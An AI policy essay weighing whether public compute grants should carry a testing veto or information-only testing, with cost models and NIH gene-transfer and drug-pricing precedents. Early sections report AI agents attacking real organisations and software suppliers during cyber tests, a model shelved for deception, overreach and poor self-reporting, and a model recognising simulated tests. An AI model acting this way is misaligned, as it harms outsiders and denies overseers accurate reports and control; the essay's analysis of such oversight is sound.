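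The tests can also harm outsiders. The AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that it had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Investigators found 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute was running without its filters against cyber misuse. Testers need to remove such filters to see what a model can do, but they should first make sure the model can't reach the internet.

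### What developers have done with bad results

The assumption that developers heed half the flags is a guess, and the known cases are mixed. In the clearest example of a developer acting on a warning, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two internal tests, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

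OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without an order from any regulator, probably at some commercial cost. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so it still had a new product to sell. A start-up with a single model would find this decision much harder. OpenAI was also acting on its own tests, which it may trust more than a government's.

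GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's safety framework. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private tester Irregular, found that using the model offensively could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it didn't break into fully hardened targets.

The AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra sometimes recognised that the setting was simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how far this explained its behaviour.

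OpenAI published these findings and released the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against cyber misuse and automatic monitoring for misaligned behaviour, but acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company thought Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

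This doesn't look like a developer ignoring a warning, and an authority with a veto might have made the same decision. The stopping rule counts only the extra harm compared with whatever people would use instead. If an authority had blocked Astra, OpenAI's customers would have kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved worse on most of the alignment tests but was less capable of cyberattacks.

OpenAI has also acted on problems before a model was ready for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It did so after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cyber tests. However, the model may already have caused damage by the time the company acted.

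The June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 is the closest known case of a developer rejecting a finding. If Anthropic was right that the problem was minor, a company that acted on every finding would have withdrawn a useful model unnecessarily.

All these cases involve large companies under close public scrutiny. A start-up that ignored a confidential report might leave no public record, so the known cases can't establish how often developers heed warnings. A compute programme could find out by recording every finding and what the developer did about it. But with six models a year and flags on about one in seven, it would collect less than one case a year.

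## Would developers still accept the compute?

A developer will take public compute if the compute is worth more to it than the conditions cost. Its outside option determines how much the compute is worth: a company that could rent the same chips for £2 million gains at most £2 million by getting them free. The conditions cost it time, the risk of a stop order, and whatever it loses by showing outsiders the model and the results. It accepts when

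*V* > *k* × *d* + *q* × *L* + *R*,

where *V* is the value of the public compute over the outside option, *k* is the cost of a day's delay, *d* is the number of days, *q* is the chance of a stop order, *L* is the loss from one, and *R* is the cost of disclosure.

This sum should include only the delays and risks that the agreement adds. Anthropic had no compute agreement covering Fable 5, but the US government made it take the model offline anyway. A developer that already expects such orders gives up less by agreeing to a veto. If Congress let an agency block any dangerous model, developers could no longer avoid a veto by refusing public compute, and most of *q* × *L* would drop out of the sum.

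Disclosure takes staff time, and developers may also have secrets leaked or lose customers over a bad report. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies in the voluntary US scheme may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that federal systems holding these details could attract attackers. The executive order in the Federal Register calls for confidentiality, intellectual property protection and safeguards against leaks by insiders to reduce these burdens. A compute agreement could easily copy those terms.

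### A worked case

Suppose a company would have to pay $30 million to rent chips for its next model. At $2 per GPU hour, that buys 15 million hours, slightly more than a training run the size of GPT-4's would need on Isambard-AI's chips. Each day of delay costs $0.5 million, disclosure costs $2 million, and a stop order costs $200 million. All these figures are invented. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars.

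| Terms | Delay | Risk of a stop | Disclosure | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-only testing, 10 days | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | Accept |
| Veto, 30 days, 10% chance of a stop | 15 | 20 | 2 | 37 | Refuse |
| Veto, 14 days, 10% chance of a stop | 7 | 20 | 2 | 29 | Accept |
| Veto, 30 days, 5% chance of a stop | 15 | 10 | 2 | 27 | Accept |

The company would accept the compute if either the delay were shorter or a stop were less likely, but the 14-day veto would leave it only $1 million better off than renting. It would refuse if the chance of a stop were above 10.5 per cent. In the earlier example, the tests flagged 13.5 of 100 models, and at that rate the 14-day veto would cost $36 million.

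With the improved access considered earlier, the tests would flag only 9.5 models in 100. The 14-day veto would then cost $28 million, and the company would accept the compute.

The government could instead make the offer more generous. To outweigh the $37 million cost of the original veto, it would have to add more than $7 million of compute for each such company. For six companies a year, that comes to over $42 million, more than four times CAISI's annual budget. Faster and more accurate testing would probably be a better use of the money, since every developer in the queue would benefit.

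Information-only testing can also lead to a stop, because the government may read the report and use its other powers. In this case the company would still accept the compute unless the report raised its chance of a stop by more than 11.5 percentage points.

The $200 million loss assumes that the company can't easily replace a blocked model. Suppose it could train a similar one on rented chips in 90 days, outside the agreement. A stop would then cost it $30 million in rent and $45 million in delay, a total of $75 million. Because the company could get around a stop this way, the original 30-day veto would cost it only $24.5 million on average, and it would sign.

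### Who has somewhere else to go

**Frontier companies** need very little from today's public programmes. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours just attacking its own GPT-5.6 Sol to find weaknesses. Sovereign AI's largest allocation is 1 million GPU hours for a whole project. xAI said in 2025 that its Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips, enough to use a million GPU hours in five hours. Companies like these would probably refuse even information-only testing in exchange for so little compute, unless they were willing to be tested anyway.

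A public offer would have to be far bigger to interest frontier companies. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million GPU hours, worth about $140 million at $2 an hour. Isambard-AI would need nearly a year and a half to finish it, even with no other users. Some frontier companies themselves supply compute to the government, as with the Genesis Mission.

**Start-ups** vary more. Larkfield, the start-up from the earlier examples, is worth £10 million and wants a million GPU hours, worth £2 million. Suppose a 30-day delay costs it £600,000 and disclosure costs £100,000. If a veto also carries a 10 per cent chance of losing the company's full value, its total expected cost is £1.7 million. If investors would pay for rented chips instead, Larkfield narrowly accepts. It refuses if the chance of loss rises to 13.5 per cent.

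If nobody will fund the rented chips, the public compute is worth far more than £2 million to Larkfield, because without it the company would have no model and might not survive. A one-in-ten chance of losing the model to a stop order is then a poor reason to refuse the compute, since Larkfield could not have built the model otherwise. The same company might therefore accept a veto in its first year and refuse it after a good funding round.

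Developers have less reason to accept conditions when the subsidy is partial. A voucher like those in some Chinese cities, covering half the $30 million bill in the worked case, is worth $15 million to a company that could pay the whole bill. That is enough to make information-only testing worth accepting, but not a veto, even one with a 14-day delay and a 5 per cent chance of a stop, which would cost the company $19 million.

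**Universities** usually have the worst alternatives to public compute. Many research groups in the NAIRR pilot would struggle to pay commercial prices. A month's delay matters less to a group whose paper will spend longer than that in peer review. But a veto over publication could harm a university more than it harms Larkfield. Many American universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor forbid publication, partly because the freedom to publish keeps much of their research outside export controls. They would find information-only testing much easier to accept. Biomedical researchers, who also depend on public grants, are the closest precedent for how academics respond to such terms.

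**State-backed national developers** may accept a veto most readily. In 2025 India's government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and promised it about 4,000 Nvidia chips for six months, which is roughly 17 million GPU hours, or $35 million at $2 an hour. Few private investors would match that offer for a model built mainly for national purposes.

Such a developer may also expect its sponsor to be lenient, because the sponsor wants the model to succeed. If the developer puts the chance of a stop at 1 per cent, it expects to lose almost nothing from the veto, and its agreement is little evidence of how strict the veto is. It could also get chips from another government that doesn't require a test, though it might then lose its standing as a national champion.

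### What companies have done when governments asked to test

No frontier company is known to have been offered free compute in exchange for accepting a veto. The closest evidence is how these companies responded to requests for testing, when they stood to gain things other than compute.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to their models before and after release, though the agreements were not legally binding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with penalties, in the same week, and that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all written to lawmakers with concerns about it. OpenAI thus welcomed voluntary testing but resisted binding rules, which fits the acceptance condition. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted such oversight to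 be national, so penalties may not have been the main objection.

The agreements that replaced these involve more companies and closer testing. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow classified testing.

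Large companies will evidently disclose a lot when they still decide whether to release their models. But the 40 evaluations don't establish an acceptance rate, because NIST doesn't report how many models developers withheld. These companies also didn't have to reveal their secrets to get chips. They may have wanted help with security, a good reputation in Washington, or a say in rules they expected.

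The response to the June 2026 executive order is harder to interpret, because the voluntary scheme began alongside the order that took Fable 5 offline. OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited the first release on 26 June to customers whose names it had shared with officials. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

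OpenAI accepted 13 days of limited release without a formal order. It called this the strongest path to wider availability within weeks, but said the process should not become the "long-term default". Anthropic's experience earlier that month can only have made a short wait seem less of a burden. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) says the voluntary scheme may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. A company that accepts a delay to avoid an export ban or keep a contract might not accept the same delay for £2 million of compute.

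In its statement on the day of its stop order, Anthropic backed a power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that the standard behind the order would halt essentially every new release by a frontier developer. If that is right, a developer facing the same standard would put *q* close to 1 and refuse almost any offer of compute. Anthropic's willingness to accept a veto depends on being able to predict when officials would use it.

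Companies have been more willing to accept auditors of their own choosing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The audits look like information-only testing at most, since the accord gives the auditors no power to stop a release.

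### Models withheld from Britain

A voluntary testing arrangement secures little when another government objects, as the UK's AI Security Institute learned in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of the month without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week.

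On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the latest models affected as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed this to the magazine when it published the article.

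The Trump administration then dropped the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. A Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), said American developers could again give Britain early access without angering the administration, but did not say whether they had resumed doing so.

Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with the institute for years, and the obstacle was their own government's request, so these events don't show that either company found British testing too burdensome. They do show a risk that the worked example leaves out. An American company that took British compute and promised to submit its model might have to break that promise or refuse a request from Washington. Before signing, it would want to know whether it could postpone the test without a penalty. Britain would want the model to stay unreleased until the test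 took place.

A developer should be more likely to keep a promise in a compute agreement than to continue a voluntary practice, because breaking the promise would lose it money. But the September requests went to companies that didn't need Britain's chips, so they can't show how a company that needed the chips would have responded.

### Uptake and stopping together

The earlier comparison of 100 models assumed that every developer accepted both designs. Now suppose some refuse, for reasons that have nothing to do with how dangerous their models are. A veto stops the dangerous models that developers submit and the tests catch. Information-only testing stops only the share of those whose developers heed the warning. If the tests are equally good, their catch rate cancels out, and the veto stops more dangerous models only when

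acceptance rate under the veto > acceptance rate under information-only testing × share of flags heeded.

If 90 per cent of developers accept information-only testing and heed half the flags, the veto needs an acceptance rate above 45 per cent to do better. If they heed nine flags in ten, it needs more than 81 per cent. The veto also needs a higher acceptance rate if it makes developers less candid. Suppose developers heed half the flags under information-only testing, but the tests catch only 60 per cent of dangerous models under a veto, compared with 80 per cent without one. The veto then needs more than 60 per cent of developers to accept.

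A programme for university groups that can't train elsewhere might meet these thresholds if their universities would sign, but one for well-funded start-ups could easily fall short. A start-up that refuses can train on private chips and escape the test. A university group that refuses may never train the model, which prevents any harm from it but also loses the research.

### The riskiest projects are the likeliest to refuse

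Developers are probably more likely to refuse the compute if their model is dangerous. They sign before training, so they can't know what the tests will find, but they know whether they are building a biology model or a customer service chatbot. They may also have seen worrying results from their previous model. The more likely a veto seems, the more a developer stands to lose by signing, and it can refuse without telling anyone what it suspects.

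To see how much this matters, suppose there are 100 companies like the one in the worked case, and both designs have a 10-day window. As before, 5 models are dangerous, and the tests flag 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Twenty of the companies work in risky fields, and they account for 4 of the 5 dangerous models. Each company knows only whether it works in a risky field.

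| | 80 ordinary projects | 20 risky projects |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of a stop | 10.9% | 24% |
| Cost of the veto | $28.75 million | $55 million |
| Decision on a $30 million offer | Accept | Refuse |

The veto keeps 80 per cent of the companies, but it stops only 0.8 dangerous models on average, along with 7.9 safe ones. All 100 companies accept information-only testing, at a cost of $7 million. If they heed half the flags, the testing stops 2 dangerous models. The 20 per cent of companies that reject the veto account for most of the danger. The simple rule doesn't account for this and would have favoured the veto, since 80 per cent is well above 50.

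The example deliberately makes the split between developers sharp. Real developers are often overconfident, and one that wrongly believes its model is harmless will sign. Careful companies may also choose risky fields, and their own testing would lower their chance of a stop. But the most capable models are usually worth the most to their developers, so *L* may be highest for the projects with the highest *q*.

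Selective refusal should be much weaker among developers with no other source of compute. A biology start-up that can't afford to rent chips still has a 76 per cent chance of having a product if it accepts a 24 per cent chance of being stopped. So a veto is most likely to reach dangerous projects that depend on the state for compute.

To attract risky projects that would otherwise decline, the government would have to offer something worth more to them than to a chatbot company. For the 20 companies in the example, the shortfall is $25 million each. More GPU hours would be an expensive way to cover it, and private clouds sell those too. A biology company might put more value on protected health data or time in a secure government laboratory, which it can't rent elsewhere.

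## What happened when public research money carried similar conditions?

No compute programme seems to have tried a veto, so the figures used so far to predict who would accept one are invented. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, has twice attached comparable conditions to its money or laboratories. Universities and hospitals that took its funds for genetic engineering needed its approval to try gene transfer on patients. Companies that worked with its scientists had to accept that it might ask them to justify the price of any drug that resulted. NIH dropped the pricing condition in 1995 and the approval requirement in 1997.

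### A veto over gene-transfer trials

In gene transfer, doctors put new genetic material into a patient's cells, usually to treat a disease. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 to deal with the risks of combining DNA from different sources. In the 1980s the committee also began reviewing the protocol, or written plan, for each gene-transfer trial, and the NIH director then gave or refused formal approval.

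The condition also applied to research that NIH did not fund. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997) states that the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for such work. A hospital with one such grant therefore needed approval even for a company-funded trial. The equivalent for public compute would be a veto over every model a recipient university trains, including those it trains on rented chips. American courts might not allow such a broad veto.

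The guidelines never became regulations, so NIH's main sanction was to withhold funding. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) describes an American researcher who avoided the committee by running a gene-transfer experiment in Italy and Israel. When this became known in 1980, NIH barred the researcher from its funding. That is a severe punishment for an academic, but it came after the experiment. A compute programme might similarly punish a developer who had already published the weights.

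Researchers knew in advance what the committee would ask, because in 1985 it drafted a list of more than 100 scientific and ethical questions, well before anyone submitted a protocol for a human trial. The committee approved its first protocol in 1988. Approval was delayed because the researchers were reluctant to hand over safety data they hoped to publish.

The committee usually met four times a year, so a protocol that just missed a meeting could wait three months to be discussed. The Federal Register (1995) records one case in which members voted 16 to 0 to defer a trial of a brain tumour treatment. On 9 August 1995 the researcher submitted a new experimental design, which a committee reviewer found acceptable, and on 10 October a full revised protocol. The committee was due to consider it on 4 and 5 December, so the next possible vote came nearly four months after the new design, although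 the researcher took two of those months to revise the protocol.

### Why NIH gave up its approval power

NIH had been loosening the process for years. It allowed written reviews between meetings for single-patient trials in 1993 and for some routine trials in 1994. From July 1995, only trials with a new method or a new target disease needed the committee's approval.

By then the committee had approved 113 protocols. NIH's July notice proposing to abolish the committee, *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), reported that only six of the next 36 protocols had needed the committee's approval. Five of those six were already in the system when the rules changed. NIH cancelled the March and June 1996 meetings because there was so little to review.

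The most important reason for ending NIH approval was that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had a veto. That veto came from statute and covered every gene-transfer trial, whoever paid for it. In 1990 NIH had been the only agency with enough expertise, but the FDA had since created its own gene therapy division. Researchers now needed two federal approvals that covered much the same safety questions.

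NIH also worried that when it cleared a trial as safe enough, people took the decision as a scientific endorsement, even though the trial might be poorly designed and based on thin early laboratory work. A safety institute that clears AI models could easily have the same problem.

The public comments were almost evenly split, with 23 in favour of ending approval and 24 against, according to NIH's revised proposal that November, also titled *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). Industry supported the change by 11 to 0, while patient and consumer groups opposed it by 6 to 0. Some opponents pointed out that the FDA didn't routinely consider ethics. Others feared that the FDA would ignore a committee that could only advise.

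NIH kept the committee but ended its approval role on 31 October 1997. Researchers still had to send their protocols to NIH as well as the FDA before starting a trial, and the committee still discussed novel ones in public. Its members had recommended that any three of them be able to trigger a full discussion, with a decision on whether to hold one within 15 working days. They voted 7 to 3, with 4 abstentions, against a motion to ask the FDA to report how it had used their advice, but 12 to 1 to make researchers report how they had responded to it.

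After 1997 the committee's work was therefore close to information-only testing, except that the researcher did not make the final decision. The FDA had its usual 30 days to put a proposed trial on hold, and local ethics and safety boards also had to approve it. The FDA deliberated in private, so the committee was the only body that examined these trials publicly.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

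Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in September 1999 after receiving gene transfer in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the Institute of Medicine, the investigations that followed found conflicts of interest among researchers, as well as failings in the oversight and reporting of serious side effects and in how the FDA shared information with NIH and the committee.

The committee approved the trial in December 1995, while it still had its veto, and the FDA kept its own veto throughout, so the loss of the committee's veto doesn't fully explain what went wrong. The problems with side-effect reports suggest that approval before a trial wasn't enough without good information afterwards.

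Many researchers sent their required side-effect reports to the FDA but not to NIH. They reported more to the agency with the veto, which complicates the argument that developers will be more candid with a body that can't stop them. But the FDA also had the force of law behind it and kept reports private, so the veto may not have been the reason. A compute agreement could avoid this gap in reporting by having developers send each report to a single address shared by the institute, the funder and any regulator.

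Three years before Gelsinger's death, NIH had justified its retreat partly by saying that early safety fears hadn't materialised in trials with more than 1,000 patients worldwide. That was weak evidence about rare deaths. Even with no deaths among 1,000 patients, the true death rate could have been as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Likewise, if a compute programme released 113 models without a disaster, that would rule out only a risk above about 2.6 per cent per model, but under the earlier formula an authority would hold back a potentially catastrophic model at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

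### How the committee's reviews ended

NIH didn't restore the veto after Gelsinger's death. In 2000 it moved the committee's public discussion ahead of the local boards' reviews so the boards could use its advice. In 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a shared database of trials and side effects.

The share of protocols that the committee discussed in public nevertheless fell from 100 per cent in 1992 to 37 per cent in 2002 and 20 per cent in 2012. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) recommended limiting individual reviews to exceptional cases. A protocol would normally qualify only if other bodies couldn't review it adequately and it involved a new technique, an unproven method of safety testing, or possible toxic effects that few people knew about. BioCentury's *NIH to reduce RAC's role* reported that NIH's director, Francis Collins, agreed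 to cut the number of reviews. NIH (2019) then announced that it would no longer register new protocols or convene the committee to review them.

### What gene transfer can teach a compute programme

NIH could give up its veto without leaving researchers to decide alone, because the FDA still had one. If a British or American compute programme gave up a veto today, the developer would usually decide alone. NIH was persuaded because its veto duplicated the FDA's. That argument would be stronger in the EU, where the European Commission can already restrict models, or in the United States if Congress created a similar power.

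Gene-transfer researchers also found it hard to avoid the NIH's conditions. A company could pay for its own trial, but it usually needed a hospital with patients and specialists, and many such hospitals took NIH money. Companies outside the rules often submitted protocols voluntarily, and by 2013 very few trials went without the committee's initial review. An AI start-up that rents private chips doesn't need a university's help to release its model, so the same condition on public compute would cover far fewer developers.

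Gene therapy also developed much more slowly than AI does. The FDA reviewed 840 applications for gene-transfer trials between 1996 and 2013, but had approved no product for sale by the end of that period. Quarterly meetings were tolerable when treatments took so long to develop. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months could lose much of each model's useful life waiting for a meeting.

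NIH's gradual relaxation would be harder to copy. Many gene-transfer trials used the same few vectors (modified viruses or other carriers that take genes into cells), so reviewers could apply some of what they learned from one trial to the next. A new AI model, however, may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. At six models a year, a compute programme would also need about 19 years to match the committee's 113 approvals. The programme could reasonably give minor updates a lighter review, but a lack of problems with old models would be a poor reason to stop testing new ones.

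### The reasonable pricing clause

In 1986 Congress let federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. Under these agreements, NIH could contribute staff, equipment and materials, but not money, and the company could negotiate a licence to any resulting invention. These agreements are closer to public compute than an ordinary grant is, because the company gets to use something the state owns.

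The AIDS drug AZT went on sale in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. Government scientists had helped develop it, and the price caused an outcry in Congress. Although no cooperative agreement had covered AZT, NIH's parent organisation responded in 1989 by adding a pricing clause to its model agreements and exclusive licences.

Under the clause, reproduced in NIH (1994), the agency could ask a company with an exclusive licence to show, in confidence, "a reasonable relationship" between the drug's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. The licence also stated that no government agency could use the clause to set prices, so the clause was formally closer to information-only testing than to a veto.

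Companies objected anyway. The Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, reported that Merck was balking at any such agreement and that Pfizer was understood to have required the clause's removal before continuing one project. In April 1994, the Congressional Research Service found that fewer firms had wanted to work with NIH since it adopted the clause. Two panels NIH convened that year heard that about ten firms were unwilling to sign.

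Industry members of the panels said the main problem was uncertainty, because they couldn't tell how or when the government might intervene. The clause didn't define "reasonable" or specify a penalty, and NIH had never enforced it. Consumer representatives suspected that companies really feared having to disclose their financial records. Some evidence of harm was hard to interpret. One NIH scientist couldn't get a company's compounds for epilepsy research, but the panel wasn't sure that the clause was the reason.

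Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, removed the clause in April 1995. He said it had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without benefiting the public enough to make up for it. NIH reported that the agreements had by then led to six products, none under an exclusive licence. The clause had therefore never applied to any of them, though it also covered exclusive licences on inventions from NIH's own laboratories.

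### Did the clause reduce the number of agreements?

The yearly counts come from NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics*. The US federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so the 1995 figure includes several months after NIH removed the clause.

| Fiscal year | Standard agreements | Materials agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1988 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1989 (clause adopted) | 42 | – | 42 |
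| 1990 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1991 | 26 | – | 26 |
| 1992 | 30 | – | 30 |
| 1993 | 41 | – | 41 |
| 1994 | 31 | – | 31 |
| 1995 (clause removed) | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 |
| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 |

NIH's *A Plan to Ensure Taxpayers' Interests are Protected* (2001), a report to Congress, attributed the flat numbers of the early 1990s to the clause and pointed to a rebound after its removal. The totals almost quintupled between 1995 and 1997, which seems to support this explanation strongly.

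But most of that increase came from a new kind of agreement. Love (2021) pointed out in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* that materials agreements, which resemble the simpler contracts NIH already used for sharing research materials, didn't exist before 1996. There were 32 standard agreements in both 1995 and 1997. Love works for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for affordable medicines, but NIH's own statistics support him on this point. He mainly objects to commentators who add the two kinds together. The chart in NIH's report to Congress showed only standard agreements, so the rebound it described was much smaller.

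Standard agreements rose from an average of 32 a year in 1990–95 to 40 in 1996–2000, but NIH's budget grew by half between the two periods. Using the budget figures Love gives, standard agreements fell from about 3.3 to 2.8 per billion dollars. They also dropped to 22 in 2006 and 23 in 2007, lower than in any year with the clause, so factors other than the clause clearly affect the number of agreements.

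The best evidence that the clause deterred agreements is probably that their number roughly doubled each year until 1989 and then stopped growing. The clause could explain the change, but a new programme may also grow quickly at first because it starts with the most obvious partners. Only one other federal agency, the Bureau of Mines, had a similar clause, so agreements at federal laboratories without one would be a useful comparison.

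The counts also weight every agreement equally. If Merck and Pfizer stayed away and smaller projects took their place, the total might not change even though NIH had lost its most valuable partners. The clause evidently deterred some large companies, but the counts can't show how much research it prevented. A compute programme would learn more by recording which developers declined an offer, what they had planned to build and which term they objected to.

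### What the pricing clause can teach a compute programme

The companies' reaction suggests that even a condition with little formal power can deter them if its consequences are unclear. An information-only agreement could also deter them if it didn't specify what the government may do with the findings.

AI developers should find it easier to predict the consequences of signing, because their field moves faster. NIH told Congress that a new drug typically reached the market 8 to 12 years after the licence, so a company that signed in 1990 had to guess what officials would call a reasonable price around 2000. An AI developer might have its test result within a year of signing, and it could see how the institute had treated earlier models. But testing could also delay its release, which the pricing clause didn't do, and it would lose more from each week of delay than a drug company would.

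Large drug companies could do research in their own laboratories, but an NIH scientist's knowledge of a disease could still be hard to replace. An AI developer with enough money can rent chips from several suppliers, so the government may have less bargaining power when it offers compute, except with developers who can't afford to rent it elsewhere.

A drug company that refused NIH's terms also avoided the only federal scrutiny of whether its drugs were affordable, because the FDA judged safety and effectiveness but not price. A gene-transfer researcher who gave up NIH money, by contrast, still faced the FDA's veto. Britain and the United States do not generally require a government test before a model's release, so an AI developer who refuses public compute today is in much the same position as the drug company.

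NIH could drop both conditions on its own authority because no law required them. Each time, it argued in part that enforcing the condition conflicted with its main job of supporting research. A minister who wanted more start-ups to accept public compute could drop a testing condition just as easily, unless the legislature had written it into law.

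## What lies between a veto and a report?

A government can give test results more force without giving a single authority unrestricted power to forbid release. Its options, in rough order of increasing force, are requiring the developer to respond publicly to the findings, asking a court to stop a release, ordering a specific fix, reserving a power to stop releases in emergencies, and awarding the compute in stages. Except for staged compute, the existing versions of these options are rules, bills and proposals for companies generally, regardless of who pays for their chips.

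### A duty to reply

Information-only testing becomes stronger if the developer must publish a reasoned answer to the findings, as it would under OpenAI's blueprint. In a compute agreement, Larkfield would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish its answer first. It could also ask a second team to recheck a finding it disputed.

This addresses the objection that a veto lets officials keep a product off the market, since nobody in government could block the model's release. But Larkfield could reply that it considers the risk acceptable and publish the weights the same day. The agreement should at least require Larkfield to publish evidence for its reply as well as reasons.

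Testers can also weaken the duty to reply by warning about everything. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would therefore recommend every fix it could think of, and a developer with forty recommendations could easily neglect the one that matters. A safety institute should mark which findings are serious, and the duty to reply should cover only those.

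### A waiting period, then a court

US merger law makes the government prove its case. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the merger can go ahead. An agency with doubts can send a "second request" for documents and data, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies substantially comply. The agencies do this for only a few per cent of deals. To block a merger once the wait ends, an agency has to persuade a federal judge.

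The judge therefore decides, the waiting period is 30 days plus any extension, and the losing side can appeal to a higher court. The agencies can also sue after a merger has gone through, so not challenging it earlier doesn't clear it permanently.

Governments can sue AI companies without a waiting period, but nothing holds the model back while the case proceeds. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

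Suppose Larkfield receives a million GPU hours under an agreement that copies the merger rules. Larkfield promises not to release the model during the waiting period, or afterwards if a court finds that the model poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

1. On day 0, Larkfield submits the model and the 30-day wait begins.
2. On day 20, the testers find the toxin problem. Government lawyers have 10 days to collect expert statements, get a minister's approval and file a case.
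3. On day 28, the lawyers aren't ready, so the institute asks Larkfield for its training data records and the design of its filter. The clock stops.
4. On day 40, Larkfield hands these over, and a new 30-day period begins.
5. On day 65, the government files its case and asks the judge to hold the model until the ruling.
6. On day 185, the judge rules, assuming the case takes four months.

Officials can't stop Larkfield on a hunch, and an institute that does nothing loses its chance to block the release. But the deadline is very tight. If the institute had a queue and started testing on day 25, it would have no evidence to take to court on day 30. It would probably send a second request to gain time, and if it did that for every model, the 30-day limit would have little effect. The number of cases should be manageable, at less than one a year.

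The wait is a bigger problem for Larkfield. Merging companies often abandon a deal once the government sues, and a start-up with a few months of cash might also give up. The government would then win without proving anything. The agreement could send the case to the independent panel described earlier instead of a court. If the panel took 28 days, Larkfield would have its answer on day 93, and the government would still have to prove to people outside the institute that the danger exists.

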